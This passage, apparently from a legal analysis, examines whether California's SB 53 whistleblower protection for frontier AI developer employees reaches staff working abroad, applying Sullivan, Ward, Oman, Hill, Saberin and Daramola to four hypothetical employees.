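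On the third question, the court applied the presumption against extraterritoriality in full. The unfair competition law defines unfair competition as "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and the court found nothing in the law's language or history to suggest that it operated outside the state. The same opinion had accepted "any" as enough to cover work inside California. *Sullivan* therefore weighs against reading SB 53's "all covered employees" and "any workplace" to include work abroad, and it weighs more heavily than *Kiobel* because it binds every court in California.

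The court then asked what conduct the law made unlawful and where it had happened. Oracle had decided at its California headquarters to treat the instructors as exempt, but the court found that this decision alone was not enough, because the unlawful act was failing to pay them. Nobody had established where the company paid their wages. The court said the unfair competition law might conceivably have applied if the underpayment took place in California, but it declined to speculate further.

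### Coverage and conflict are separate questions

The California Supreme Court divided the first question into two parts. A court first asks whether the statute, properly interpreted, covers the work. It then asks which law should prevail, but only if another jurisdiction also claims to regulate the same work.

An employee abroad must show first that the California statute covers him, and then that California law should apply instead of the foreign law. The secondee might argue that California has a greater interest than Britain in hearing about a model built in San Francisco. That may be a good answer to the second question, but it does not show that section 1107.1 covers him. If it doesn't, the court has no Californian protection to weigh against British law. In *Sullivan*, the third claim failed on the first question, and the court did not compare state interests for it.

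The two stages partly overlap, since the wish to avoid friction with other sovereigns is a reason for the presumption and also the subject of the second stage. But the employee abroad faces a presumption against her only at the first stage. At the second, the court compares the two laws on their merits.

At the second stage, California courts rely on governmental interest analysis, which they had used for over four decades by 2011. The court first decides whether the two laws differ on the point in dispute. If they do, it examines each jurisdiction's interest in having its own law applied, to see whether there is a true conflict. If there is, it applies the law of the jurisdiction whose interest would suffer more if the court set its law aside. Judges can determine these interests without hearing evidence.

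The overtime laws differed. California required one and a half times normal pay after eight hours in a day or forty in a week. It also required that rate for the first eight hours on a seventh working day, and double pay for any further hours that day. Colorado required one and a half times normal pay only after twelve hours in a day or forty in a week. Arizona had no overtime law, so the federal rule of forty hours a week applied. Neither Colorado nor federal law required double pay.

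At the second step the court doubted that there was a true conflict. California had a strong interest in all work done within its borders, while Colorado's overtime rules covered only work in Colorado and Arizona had no overtime rules. Oracle pointed out that both states extended workers' compensation to some residents injured elsewhere. The court took this as proof that they knew how to apply their laws outside their borders and had not done so for overtime. Neither state had shown any wish to stop its residents from earning California overtime while they worked in California. Oracle also argued that the two states wanted to offer their businesses a lightly regulated environment. The court replied that each state may do that within its own borders but has no legitimate interest in shielding a company from California law for work done in California.

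The court still went through the third step, assuming for argument's sake that a true conflict existed. Without California law, visiting instructors would lose the protection entirely, and employers would have a reason to replace Californians with cheaper visitors. Applying California law would barely harm Colorado's and Arizona's interests. The court therefore chose California law.

The reasoning is convincing for overtime, but at each step California's interest came from the instructors working there. For a researcher in London, the same reasoning gives Britain the interest in her working conditions, so California would need another basis for its interest, such as the danger to the public or its regulation of the company.

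### What the Constitution would allow

The presumption concerns what the Legislature intended. Whether California has the power to protect an employee abroad is a constitutional question that the California Supreme Court has mostly avoided. Sloss assumed without deciding that the state could compensate injuries elsewhere. In *Tidewater*, Chin concluded that California could regulate the employment of its residents on the high seas, so long as there was no conflict with federal law. He cited *Skiriotes v. Florida* (1941), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Florida to punish one of its citizens for using banned diving equipment to collect sponges, even assuming he was outside Florida's waters. Employment in London is different because Britain governs it, while no other government regulates employment on the high seas.

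A later salmon case fits SB 53 better. In 1932 Juan Palma, who was neither a US citizen nor a resident of California, signed on aboard a steamer in San Francisco harbour to work a canning season in Alaska. The commission awarded him compensation, and his employer challenged the award in *Alaska Packers Assn. v. Industrial Acc. Com* (1934). The California Supreme Court upheld it, as did the US Supreme Court in 1935. Palma's job closely resembled Anderson's, but the Legislature had since extended the act, and the Constitution did not prevent it from doing so. This is good evidence that the Legislature could have protected the secondee, whom a California company hired in California, if it had chosen to.

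The due process clause sets the outer limit. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), which *Sullivan* quotes, the US Supreme Court held that a state may not take away the rights of people beyond its borders "having no relation to anything done or to be done within them". The secondee's employment is clearly related to California. The local hire's position is more doubtful because she signed a British contract with a British company, and her main connection to California is the model she tests. *Sullivan* did not decide whether due process would also have barred the instructors' unfair competition claim for work in other states, because that claim had already failed under the presumption.

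Companies more often rely on the commerce clause, which gives Congress power over interstate and foreign commerce. Courts have long read it to limit state laws too, a rule known as the dormant commerce clause. Before 2023, a company could argue that this rule almost always forbade state laws that controlled business outside the state. The pork industry made that argument against Proposition 12, a California law that bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in. Nearly all pork sold in California comes from other states, so out-of-state farmers would bear most of the cost.

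Justice Gorsuch, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), rejected the argument. The older decisions the industry cited had struck down protectionist laws, such as a New York rule that denied out-of-state dairy farmers the advantage of their lower prices, but had not generally banned state laws with effects elsewhere. Gorsuch noted that many state laws, perhaps most, influence behaviour in other states. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) also describes the decision as narrowing the doctrine.

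*Ross* also weakens one passage in *Sullivan*. The California court said there that the Constitution does not permit a state to "project its regulatory regime" into another, citing *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Gorsuch's opinion in *Ross* confined *Healy* to protectionism, so an employer can no longer treat the passage as settling the matter.

But *Ross* leaves limits on California's power to regulate abroad. Proposition 12 regulates sales inside California and affects farms elsewhere through those sales, whereas applying section 1107.1 to a dismissal in London would regulate that dismissal directly. Gorsuch distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which a plurality of the Court refused to enforce an Illinois law that directly regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. The secondee and his Californian employer are connected to California,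 but a British subsidiary's dismissal of a British employee comes much closer to *MITE*. *Ross* also dealt only with trade among the states. The commerce clause covers trade with foreign nations too, and courts may be less tolerant of state regulation there.

These doubts also influence how a court reads the statute. The court in *Sullivan* said that it would avoid an interpretation that raised serious constitutional questions if the words reasonably allowed another. Reading section 1107.1 to protect every safety researcher in the world would raise such questions, while reading it to protect Californian employees on foreign assignments would raise few. Constitutional doubt is therefore a reason to prefer a modest extension to an unlimited one, but it doesn't require the court to adopt any extension.

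### The traveller and the secondee

For the traveller, the first step is to locate the unlawful act, as the court did in *Sullivan*. Section 1107.1 forbids retaliation. The company might argue that the matter falls outside the state because she made her report at a foreign training site. But the report only gives her the protection, and the company breaks the law when it punishes her for it. She loses a job in San Francisco, so the retaliation occurs in California. On that view, she does not need the law to reach beyond the state, and the matching presumption favours her.

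The company's better argument, though still a weak one, would be that section 1107.1 stops applying while she is away. *Tidewater* discussed an absence of hours, and under *Sullivan* the overtime law applied to the full weeks that visitors spent in California. An employer could infer that a San Franciscan loses California's protection for each full week she spends elsewhere. That inference is weak even for overtime, and Kruger later clarified that *Sullivan* had not held that California's employment laws never apply when someone works partly outside the state. The inference is weaker still for retaliation. Overtime accrues by the day and the week, so a court can assign each week to a place, but a dismissal ends the whole job, and three weeks abroad do not change where that job was.

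If the company relied on the law of the country she visited, its argument would be weak, because that country has little interest in a visitor's dismissal from a job in San Francisco. In *Sullivan* the court also accepted that a state has an interest, at least in the abstract, in protecting a resident who travels for a local employer and would otherwise have no state's protection. She may well be in that position, because three weeks is a short time to acquire employment rights in a foreign country.

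The secondee has a much harder case. He works in London, and the most natural description of what happened is that he lost a job there. On that view, the retaliation occurred outside California, so he has to overcome the presumption with the same evidence from SB 53's text, purpose and history that fell short before.

*Sullivan* leaves the overseas worker one possible argument, because the court did not decide whether the place of payment would matter. His salary comes from a California payroll, and the payments stop there when the company dismisses him. But the analogy is loose, because the court was discussing a law that the employer broke by failing to pay, while the dismissal violates section 1107.1 whether or not he loses pay.

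He might also cite the Labor Code section that the court quoted in the instructors' favor, which extends state protections to people "who are or who have been employed, in this state". That would include him if he worked in San Francisco before his posting. But this reading would give lifelong protection to anyone who had ever held a job in California, and the section only makes existing protections available. A court seems unlikely to rely on it for events after he moved to London.

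If the secondee did get past the presumption, the comparison of laws would be easier for him. Oracle lost that stage partly because Colorado and Arizona had no interest in denying their residents a better remedy. Britain likewise has no obvious interest in preventing him from recovering more from his Californian employer. The company would reply that Britain has set its own terms for dismissals in London, and that those terms deserve the same respect California claimed for its own territory. On that view, there would be a true conflict if British law were less generous than California's. The result would then depend on how the court compared California's interest in warnings about dangerous models with Britain's interest in a uniform rule for its workplaces.

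*Sullivan* concerned visitors to California from other US states. It did not decide whether any California employment law still covers an employee who leaves the state for weeks or years, or how to weigh a foreign country's law against California's. The court also limited its first answer to overtime. It warned that it might have decided differently on pay stubs or holiday pay, where California's interest could be weaker, and it did not indicate how strong that interest would be for whistleblowers. In *Ward*, the court extended this statute-by-statute approach by asking which connections to California are enough for a particular law to apply, starting with where the employee mainly works.

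## Would Ward v. United Airlines make the main place of work decisive?

In *Ward v. United Airlines* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that an employee's principal place of work decides whether the state's pay-statement law covers them. If the same test applied to section 1107.1, the traveller would keep her protection and the local hire would have none. The secondee would probably lose, and the divided worker's claim would depend on which office counts as his base. But the court limited its test to pay statements, and later courts have extended it to other pay rules more readily than to dismissals.

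### Pilots, flight attendants and their pay statements

Charles Ward was a pilot for United, and Felicia Vidrio and Paul Bradley were flight attendants. All three lived in California, but United was a Delaware corporation headquartered in Illinois, and its crews did most of their work in the air outside California.

Section 226 of the Labor Code requires employers to give workers an itemised statement of each wage payment. The three complained that United's statements gave a post office box instead of a street address and left out their hours and hourly rates. Two federal judges ruled for United. One held that the pilots did not work principally in California. The other held that the flight attendants would lose under that test and under a broader one that counted where employees lived. The Ninth Circuit then asked the California Supreme Court whether section 226 covers someone who lives,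 receives pay and pays income tax in California but does not work mainly in any one state.

Each side relied on a territorial presumption. United argued that the claim would extend California law beyond the state's borders because the crews worked mostly elsewhere. The crews argued that the claim was an ordinary domestic one because they lived and received their pay in California. Kruger saw some truth in both arguments, since an airline crew's employment lies partly inside and partly outside any given state. She did not accept that any effect outside California rules out its law, or that any effect inside California is enough to apply it, so a presumption could not settle the case.

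She wrote that the better question is "what kinds of California connections will suffice" to trigger the particular statute, and the answer may differ between statutes. She noted that courts elsewhere had sometimes applied one state's law to work done in another. For example, a Massachusetts court applied that state's wage law to a travelling salesperson who lived in Florida and worked in more than 19 states for a Massachusetts employer.

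The reframed question helps staff abroad a little. The secondee works in London for a California employer, so the company cannot defeat his claim merely by calling it extraterritorial. He still has to show that his connections to California are the ones that matter under section 1107.1.

### How the court built the test

Section 226 contains no express geographic limit, so the court inferred one from its purpose. The statute is meant to let employees check whether they were paid correctly for their work, which suggested that the relevant connection is where they do the work. It also requires a single statement for each pay period, usually about two weeks. An employee who works in several states during that period should not receive a separate statement under each state's law, so one state's law has to govern the whole period.

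United proposed using the law of the state where an employee does all or most of the work. Kruger accepted this for employees who work mostly in one state. But many truck drivers, train conductors and flight crews don't, and if every state adopted United's rule, no state would protect them. The history of section 226 also weighed against excluding them, because the Legislature passed it in 1943 at the request of railway workers, whose cheques showed only a net amount that they could not verify.

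The court therefore adopted a test with two steps:

1. Section 226 applies to an employee who spends the majority of working time in California.
2. If an employee does not spend a majority in any one state, section 226 applies if she does some work in California and has her base of operations there, meaning the physical place where she presents herself to begin work.

A pilot's base is the home airport that the airline designates. The court took the idea of a base from unemployment insurance, where legislators had long needed a way to assign mobile workers to a single state. The insurance rules have further criteria for workers with no base, but the court did not decide whether to adopt them.

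Ward had also asked the court to consider where employees live, receive their pay and pay tax. Kruger thought the places of payment and taxation followed from residence, and she gave residence no weight. *Sullivan* had established that workers do not lose California's protection by living elsewhere, and she reasoned that someone who works elsewhere should not gain it by living in California. Section 226 lets employers keep pay records either at the workplace or at a central location in California. If residence counted, a business that operated only in Stateline, Nevada, might have to keep pay records in California because one employee lived in neighbouring South Lake Tahoe.

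The court also treated the employer's location as irrelevant. It declined to ask where the employer had acted, an approach it considered unworkable for pay rules.

These exclusions hurt the secondee more than any of the other three employees. His strongest connections to California are his employer and his payroll, and perhaps a home and a tax return there. None of these counts under the *Ward* test, which leaves only his past work in San Francisco.

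### Flight attendants with a few hours in California

The court decided a companion case, *Oman v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.* (2020), on the same day, also in an opinion by Kruger. The plaintiffs were four flight attendants for Delta, which is based in Georgia. Dev Oman lived in New York and had his home base at an airport there. Michael Lehr lived in Nevada but was based at a California airport. The other two lived and were based in California. The four spent between 2.6% and 14% of their working time in California.

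None of them worked mostly in one state, so their rights under section 226 depended on where they were based. Oman had no claim, while Lehr could have one even though he lived in Nevada.

Oman asked only for a California wage statement covering the hours he worked on the ground in the state. The court refused, because a section 226 statement covers a whole pay period and employees would struggle to work out their pay from a separate statement for each state. It accepted that this would leave some work in California uncovered and cover some work elsewhere. It applied the same test to section 204, which sets paydays. But it did not decide whether California's minimum wage applies to brief stops in the state, because Delta paid more than the minimum.

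The court also recognised that coverage can change during a job. Kruger gave the example of a flight attendant who becomes a gate agent at Los Angeles International Airport. Moving an attendant to a different home airport can likewise bring her under section 226 or take her out of it, and a two-year posting to London is at least as big a change.

### The four employees in numbers

Suppose that each of the four example employees works 240 days a year over 48 weeks, and that the secondee worked in San Francisco for three years before his posting and lost his job one year into it. The table applies the *Ward* test to them as if it governed dismissals.

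| Employee | Period measured | Time in California | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Last year | 94% | San Francisco | Covered |
| Traveller | A pay period spent entirely abroad | 0% | San Francisco | Probably not covered |
| Secondee | Last year | 0% | London | Not covered |
| Secondee | Last two years | 50% | London | Not covered |
| Secondee | Whole four years | 75% | London | Covered |
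| Local hire | Any | 0% | London | Not covered |
| Divided worker: 40% San Francisco, 35% Dublin, 25% Tokyo | Last year | 40% | San Francisco | Covered |
| Divided worker, same split | Last year | 40% | Dublin | Not covered |
| Divided worker: 40% San Francisco, just over 50% Dublin | Last year | 40% | San Francisco | Not covered |

The divided worker spends 96 days in San Francisco, 84 in Dublin and 60 in Tokyo. San Francisco has the largest share but not a majority, so the result depends on where he is based. This researcher's base is harder to identify than a pilot's, because he presents himself for work at three offices. A court would probably look at which office his contract names, where he keeps a permanent desk and where he returns between trips. If the evidence did not point to any of the three, his case would be one that Ward left open. A court might then ask which office directs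 his work, and since he has a California employer, the answer could well be San Francisco.

If he moved 37 of his Tokyo days to Dublin, he would still work 96 days in San Francisco, but he would work 121 in Dublin, just over half his working days. California law would no longer cover him, although his connection to California would be unchanged. This would be true even if he were based in San Francisco, because the court considers an employee's base only when the employee doesn't do most of his work in one place.

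His lawyer could argue that *Ward* refers to a majority of work in "any one state", and that Ireland is not a state in that sense. This would probably fail, because the court wanted to avoid conflicts with other sovereigns, and Ireland is a sovereign with its own employment law. His employer could argue that a base of operations matters only for interstate transportation workers, since the formal answer to the Ninth Circuit mentions it only for them, and he is a researcher. This argument is also weak, because the reasoning in both opinions extends to "others" who do not spend most of their time in one state.

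The local hire would fail the test even if she spent two weeks a year in San Francisco. That would be about 4% of her time, within the range of the four attendants in *Oman*, and she would still work mostly in London. Aceves (2024), in *Golden State boundaries*, reads *Ward* and *Oman* as supporting a rule of thumb that California law does not cover people who never work in the state or do so only irregularly. He was writing in a magazine for plaintiffs' lawyers, who would benefit from a wider rule.

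### Over what period should a court measure?

Section 226 requires one wage statement per pay period, so the pay period is the measuring period. Section 1107.1 has no equivalent requirement, and the choice of period can change the result.

The secondee has the strongest case if a court looks at his whole employment, because he worked in San Francisco for three of the four years. If the court looks at the last two years, he split his time equally between San Francisco and London. Neither city has a majority, so his base decides, and he now reports to an office in London. Over the last year or the last pay period, he did no work in California. If he returned to San Francisco for two weeks every quarter, he would spend about 17% of the year there, more than any of the attendants in *Oman*, but he would still work mostly in London.

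Counting work over the whole employment would produce odd results. Someone who worked in San Francisco for ten years and then moved permanently to London would keep California's protection for nearly ten more years, while a colleague who moved after one year would lose it within a year. This approach also fits badly with the gate agent example, in which the employee's current job determines which law applies.

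A single pay period is too short to determine whether California law covers a dismissal. The traveller's trip lasts 15 working days, and a half-month pay period has about 11. If she leaves on the first day of a pay period, she does all of that period's work abroad. On a literal reading of *Oman*, California's rules would not govern her pay statement for that period, though the court was not considering an employee in her position. Applied to a dismissal, that reading would be absurd, because a company could wait until a researcher went abroad and then dismiss her without breaking California law. If the divided worker spent a month at a time in each city, he would likewise gain and lose protection as he travelled.

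A court that applied *Ward* to dismissals would do better to ask where the employee's job was ordinarily located at the time of the retaliation. It could look at the pattern of work over several months and the employer's plans for the months ahead. On that approach, the traveller's job is in San Francisco. The secondee's is in London during the posting, although he could point to his expected return. His case would be stronger if the company had sent him for three months instead of two years.

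### From pay statements to whistleblowers

In footnote 10 of *Ward*, Kruger limited her analysis to section 226, writing that it would not necessarily apply to California's laws on the minimum wage, equal pay or harassment. The footnote does not mention whistleblowers, but its reasoning also applies to laws that protect them. A court considering section 1107.1 therefore has to do its own analysis, first identifying SB 53's purpose and then deciding which connections to California matter for it.

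The best argument against using the place of work is that SB 53 is meant to protect the public. Section 226 benefits the employee who reads her pay statement, so it made sense to look to where she earned the pay. Coverage under SB 53 could depend on a different connection, such as where the company builds the model. That would help the local hire if the parent company trained the model in California.

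The practical reason for choosing a single state's law is also weaker here, because a company can more easily obey two bans on retaliation than issue ten pay statements.

However, the Legislature protected only warnings from employees with certain responsibilities, and only by restricting what their employer may do to them. A contractor who red-teams the same model may have equally valuable information, yet the Legislature removed contractors from the bill. That removal would make no sense if the public's interest in a warning were enough to bring someone within section 1107.1. SB 53 pursues its public purpose through the employment relationship, and the place of work is a natural way to locate that relationship. In *Ward*, United quoted a 1976 US Supreme Court decision about union agreements on oil tankers, which described the job site as the centre of the employment relationship because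 the work done there is the reason the relationship exists.

Some of *Ward*'s reasoning is also broader than its holding. Kruger observed that many Labor Code provisions concern work done in California, and section 1107.1 is in the Labor Code. She also described her test as limiting "a California employment statute's scope" to cases where California has a closer relationship to the work than any other state. An employer would quote that phrase, and an employee would cite footnote 10 in response.

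There is also a practical argument for the test. A safety researcher has to decide whether to report before she knows how the company will react. She knows where she works, but not which manager might dismiss her or from which office. Under a rule based on the place of work, she can find out in advance whether California law protects her, and the company can determine which workers it must notify of their rights. The court in *Ward* valued this kind of certainty for both sides, and that certainty matters more to someone about to risk her job than to someone checking a pay statement.

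Given these arguments, the place of work would probably count heavily under section 1107.1. SB 53's public purpose is more likely to help workers in close cases than to extend protection to the local hire. If the evidence about the divided worker's base were evenly balanced, a court could rely on that purpose, and on the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally, to find that his base was in San Francisco.

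### Where later courts have taken the test

Some courts have treated the *Ward* test as the rule for the Labor Code in general. In *Paparella v. Plume Design, Inc.* (2022), an Arizona resident's suit for wrongful dismissal, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the employee's principal place of work the appropriate test for applying the code outside the state. A Los Angeles trial judge quoted that statement the following year (Cunningham 2023, *Tentative Ruling*). If the statement is right, the test applies to sections 1102.5 and 1107.1, like the rest of the code. But the statement is hard to reconcile with *Ward*, which requires a separate analysis of each statute, and a federal trial court's reading of California law does not bind the state's courts.

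The case most relevant to whistleblowers concerned Stella Hill, a truck driver who lived in Sacramento. On 4 March 2024 she was hired at the West Sacramento office of a trucking company, which told her that her assignments would begin and end in California. Her first route took her from Stockton to Texas and then through Kansas, Arkansas and Michigan. She noticed a problem with the brakes, and an inspection in Michigan led her to believe that the truck broke federal safety rules. According to her complaint, the company refused to let her get it repaired there, told her to drive on to South Carolina, and dismissed her for complaining when she arrived there on 15 March.

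In *Hill v. Gergun Transportation Inc* (2024), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the plaintiff clearly met the *Ward* test because she did not work mostly in any one state, did some work in California, and began her work there. The judge therefore allowed two claims to proceed, one for final wages under section 201 and one for expenses under section 2802. The section 201 claim had a precedent in *Bernstein v. Virgin America* (2021), where the Ninth Circuit extended the test to the final wages of flight attendants based in California. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that a deadline for final pay is a technical rule, much like the rule on pay statements.

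Hill's whistleblower claim under section 1102.5 failed even though she passed the *Ward* test. The judge asked whether her work had a substantial connection to California, considering both the place of employment and the material elements of the claim. Her base satisfied the first, but he gave more weight to where the company decided to dismiss her, which by her own account was South Carolina.

The judge took this approach from retaliation cases, including one under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, California's main law against discrimination at work. In *Sexton v. Spirit Airlines, Inc.* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California used *Ward* to help identify an airline employee's place of employment, but he lost because his employer had decided in Florida to fire him. The Ninth Circuit (2024) later adopted the same substantial-connection question when it upheld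 the dismissal of a discrimination claim by a man named Kane. Its decision was an unpublished memorandum, which does not set a precedent.

The secondee could use the reasoning in *Hill* if his company had promised him a job in San Francisco after his posting. The driver, Hill, had worked for her employer for less than two weeks, and the judge found that she was based in California partly because of what it had told her about future assignments. But she was also doing the work she had been hired to do, on a route that started in California, whereas the secondee has reported to an office in London every working day for a year.

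Under *Hill*, the divided worker might lose, even with a base in San Francisco, if a manager in Dublin decided to dismiss him. The traveller could face the same objection if someone at the foreign training site made the decision, though she would reply that the company had ended a job in San Francisco.

The newest appellate decision also does not make the place of work decisive, but in a way that could help staff abroad. Mayer Brown's *Does California Employment Law Follow Workers Across State Lines?* (2026) describes *Saberin v. Alation*, which the California Court of Appeal decided on 30 July 2026. Pejman Saberin worked remotely from Utah for a software company headquartered in California. The company dismissed him after an arrest in Florida that did not lead to a conviction, and he sued under two California statutes that restrict employers' use of arrest records, including section 432.7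 of the Labor Code.

The court followed *Ward*'s method of examining each statute's text, purpose and history, but it did not apply *Ward*'s test. Saberin did no work in California, so his claim would have failed under that test. The court instead asked whether the company's unlawful conduct had a sufficient connection to the state, and found that it did not.

*Saberin* is therefore evidence against *Paparella*'s view that one test governs the whole Labor Code. The *Saberin* court's reasoning also applies to section 1107.1, since that section and the arrest-record law both restrict what an employer may do to an employee, and neither concerns pay for work in a particular place. But arrest-record laws protect workers from unfair treatment and lack SB 53's public purpose. Mayer Brown warns employers against treating the decision as a general rule and notes that whistleblower protections may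 have a different reach.

Under *Ward*, the secondee's year in London would probably defeat his claim, but under *Saberin* he would still have an argument if his managers in San Francisco made the decision to dismiss him.

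## Have courts applied California whistleblower law to an employee abroad?

In February 2024, the Ninth Circuit held in *Daramola v. Oracle America* that section 1102.5 did not protect an employee who lived and worked in Canada. He worked for a foreign subsidiary of a Californian software company, much as the local hire works for the British subsidiary of a Californian laboratory, so the decision weakens her case. It is less relevant to the secondee, and the court dealt with California law in two paragraphs.

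### A project manager in Montreal

FindLaw's *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc* reproduces the opinion, which takes the facts as Tayo Daramola alleged them. Daramola is a Canadian citizen who lived in Montreal throughout the dispute. He worked remotely for Oracle Canada, though his offer letter assigned him to an office in Canada, and Canadian law governed his employment agreement. His supervisors worked for a sister company, Oracle America. Oracle Corporation, the defendant in *Sullivan*, owned both companies.

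In July 2017, Daramola became lead project manager for Campus Store Solution, a subscription service for college bookstores, at institutions in Texas, Utah and Washington. He came to believe that Oracle was promising features it could not deliver, at least at the agreed price. He reported the suspected fraud to Oracle America and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and then lost his role on the project. Douglas Riseberg, his supervisor at Oracle America, offered him a place on another Campus Store project. When Daramola again refused to take part in fraud, Riseberg withdrew the offer and lowered his performance rating. Daramola resigned in a letter to Oracle Canada's human resources department in Montreal.

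He sued Oracle America and several of its employees in a federal court in California. He brought federal whistleblower claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars public companies from retaliating against employees who report fraud, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which protects people who report securities violations to the SEC. He also sued under section 1102.5 and California's unfair competition law, and under a federal racketeering statute.

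Judge James Donato dismissed the case before trial. He first dismissed the claims against four individual defendants because they lived and worked outside California and the court had no jurisdiction over them. Riseberg appears to have been one of the four. Donato's final order, *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 7 June 2022), dismissed the remaining claims. He observed that Daramola had not alleged that he was ever paid in California, worked there or suffered any retaliation there. The complaint's only link to the state was that a company in Redwood City, California, owned his employer. Daramola added in a late declaration that Oracle had asked him to work in New York part of the time, but Donato thought this made no difference to a Canadian employee who lived in Canada.

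### The federal test

On appeal, the Ninth Circuit began with the federal whistleblower claims. It applied a two-step test that the US Supreme Court has developed since 2010 to decide whether a federal statute covers events abroad:

1. The court asks whether Congress clearly indicated that the particular provision applies to foreign conduct. If Congress did, a plaintiff can sue even over events that took place entirely abroad.
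2. If Congress did not, the court identifies the provision's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates and the people or interests it protects. The claim can go ahead if the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States, even if other events happened elsewhere. If that conduct took place abroad, the claim fails, whatever else happened in the United States.

At step one, the court readily concluded that neither anti-retaliation provision applies to foreign conduct. Neither provision mentions such conduct, while other parts of the same two acts expressly cover it. Every court that had considered the question had reached the same conclusion.

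At step two, the court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley provision focuses on protecting employees from retaliation at work, so the result depended on where Daramola's employment relationship was located. If the focus had been fraud, he could have pointed to American colleges buying a faulty American product.

Daramola had American supervisors, colleagues and customers, and he submitted his hours to Oracle America. But he was a Canadian living in Canada, with a Canadian employer and a contract under Canadian law. The court called these Canadian ties the fundamental features of his employment and held that together they outweighed the American ones. It did not rank them, so the opinion gives little guidance for cases in which some of those features are American and others are foreign.

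Daramola's main argument was that he worked in the United States whenever he logged in to Oracle's web servers in California. The court replied that connections to American servers are so common that this theory would nearly eliminate the presumption against extraterritoriality. The same reasoning would apply to a researcher in London who tests a model running on computers in California.

The court did not decide the focus of the Dodd-Frank provision, because Daramola had not argued that it differed from that of Sarbanes-Oxley. That open question could matter to SB 53. Dodd-Frank is meant to bring information to the SEC, and it pays rewards even to people who are not employees, so a court might find that it protects more than the employment relationship. Someone suing under section 1107.1 could argue the same about SB 53, which is also meant to bring information to the authorities. But section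 1107.1 is closer to Sarbanes-Oxley in that it offers no rewards, protects only employees, and covers complaints that never leave the company.

### Hong Kong, Latin America and Taiwan

The Ninth Circuit relied on three earlier appellate decisions, and the employee lost in all three. The table compares the facts of the four cases with those of the two example employees who are most settled abroad.

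| Employee | Where they lived or worked | Employer | Ties to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daramola (2024) | Montreal | Canadian subsidiary, contract under Canadian law | American supervisors and customers; Californian servers |
| Garvey (2022) | Tokyo, then Hong Kong | Local subsidiaries, last contract under Hong Kong law | US citizen; reported to superiors in New York |
| Carnero (2006) | Argentina and Brazil | Local subsidiaries, contract under Argentine law | Frequent trips to Massachusetts; close control by the parent's staff there |
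| Liu Meng-Lin (2014) | Taiwan | Chinese subsidiary of a German company | Parent listed on the New York Stock Exchange |
| The local hire | London | British subsidiary | Tests a model that the Californian parent may have trained |
| The secondee | London, for two years | Californian company | Hired and paid in California; worked there before |

Christopher Garvey was a lawyer for Morgan Stanley's subsidiaries in Japan and Hong Kong. He told his superiors in New York that colleagues were breaking American securities law, and travelled there to help with the investigation. He resigned in 2016 after a pay cut and, he said, pressure from his superiors. Judge Edwards (2022) rejected his Sarbanes-Oxley claim in *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board*, a case Garvey argued himself before the federal appeals court in Washington.

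Several of Garvey's arguments resemble ones that a laboratory employee abroad might make under SB 53. He pointed out that Sarbanes-Oxley exists to protect American investors, who can lose money through fraud in Hong Kong as easily as in New York. Edwards answered that the anti-retaliation provision lets certain employees of certain companies sue for retaliation, not for fraud, and that the act's larger purpose does not change that. Section 1107.1 similarly lets an employee sue the company for dismissing her, but not for endangering the public.

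Garvey also argued that the provision must protect staff abroad because it binds foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States. Edwards replied that a law can bind a company without covering all its overseas staff. He cited *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on employment discrimination did not apply abroad, even though the law defined "employer" broadly. His reply is also a good answer to the argument that SB 53 protects staff abroad because its definition of a frontier developer has no geographic limit.

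He also argued that the fraud laws mentioned in the provision apply to some conduct abroad. Edwards thought their reach was irrelevant because an employee needs only to reasonably believe that someone has broken those laws, not prove it. Section 1107.1 likewise requires only reasonable cause to believe that a danger exists. On this reasoning, the section would not protect employees in every country merely because a catastrophic risk can threaten people anywhere.

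One part of *Garvey* applies less well to SB 53. Edwards noted that the federal rules on where to bring a claim assume that the violation occurred, or the employee lived, in the United States. But SB 53's injunction clause also lets an employee petition in a county where the employer does business, and a foreign posting does not rule that out.

The Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds that Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially* says *Garvey* read the statute correctly but regrets the result, because lawbreaking abroad can hurt American investors as much as lawbreaking at home, yet the provision does not protect employees abroad who might report it. The post concludes that only Congress can close the gap. SB 53 would leave a similar gap if section 1107.1 did not apply abroad, and only California's Legislature could close it.

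In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), the federal appeals court in Boston ruled against an Argentine citizen who worked for the Argentine and Brazilian subsidiaries of a Delaware corporation. The court assumed for argument's sake that Sarbanes-Oxley covered both him and his employer, but he still lost because he worked abroad. He had argued that the parent company's staff in Massachusetts exercised extensive and continuous control over his work. Many employees of foreign subsidiaries could not show that much supervision by the parent, so *Carnero* is a serious obstacle for the local hire.

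The court also found no sign in the legislative history that Congress had thought about employees overseas. Judging by SB 53's committee papers, the California legislature doesn't seem to have thought about them either, and a laboratory would no doubt point that out.

*Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* (2014) is less useful to a laboratory. The employee, a Taiwanese citizen living in Taiwan, worked for the Chinese arm of a German company and sued under Dodd-Frank. The federal appeals court in New York found the case foreign by any reasonable definition and did not go on to identify the provision's focus. It also declined to define the exact boundary between domestic and foreign cases. The local hire's employer has a Californian parent company, so her case is much closer to that boundary than his was.

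### Two paragraphs on California law

The Ninth Circuit rejected the state claims for the same reasons as the federal ones. It quoted California's presumption from *Sullivan* and held that the California laws Daramola cited did not overcome it, and that he had not shown enough relevant conduct in California. It called his argument about the servers "plainly insufficient". Anthony Oncidi, a lawyer who represents employers, summarises the decision as holding that neither the federal nor the state provisions protected a Canadian working out of Canada for a Canadian subsidiary.

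The court did not examine the wording, purpose or history of section 1102.5. It relied on *Sullivan* to say that the presumption held, but the passage in *Sullivan* that applied the presumption concerned the unfair competition law. Neither the court's decision nor Donato's order mentioned *Ward*, in which the California Supreme Court had held that each employment statute needs its own analysis.

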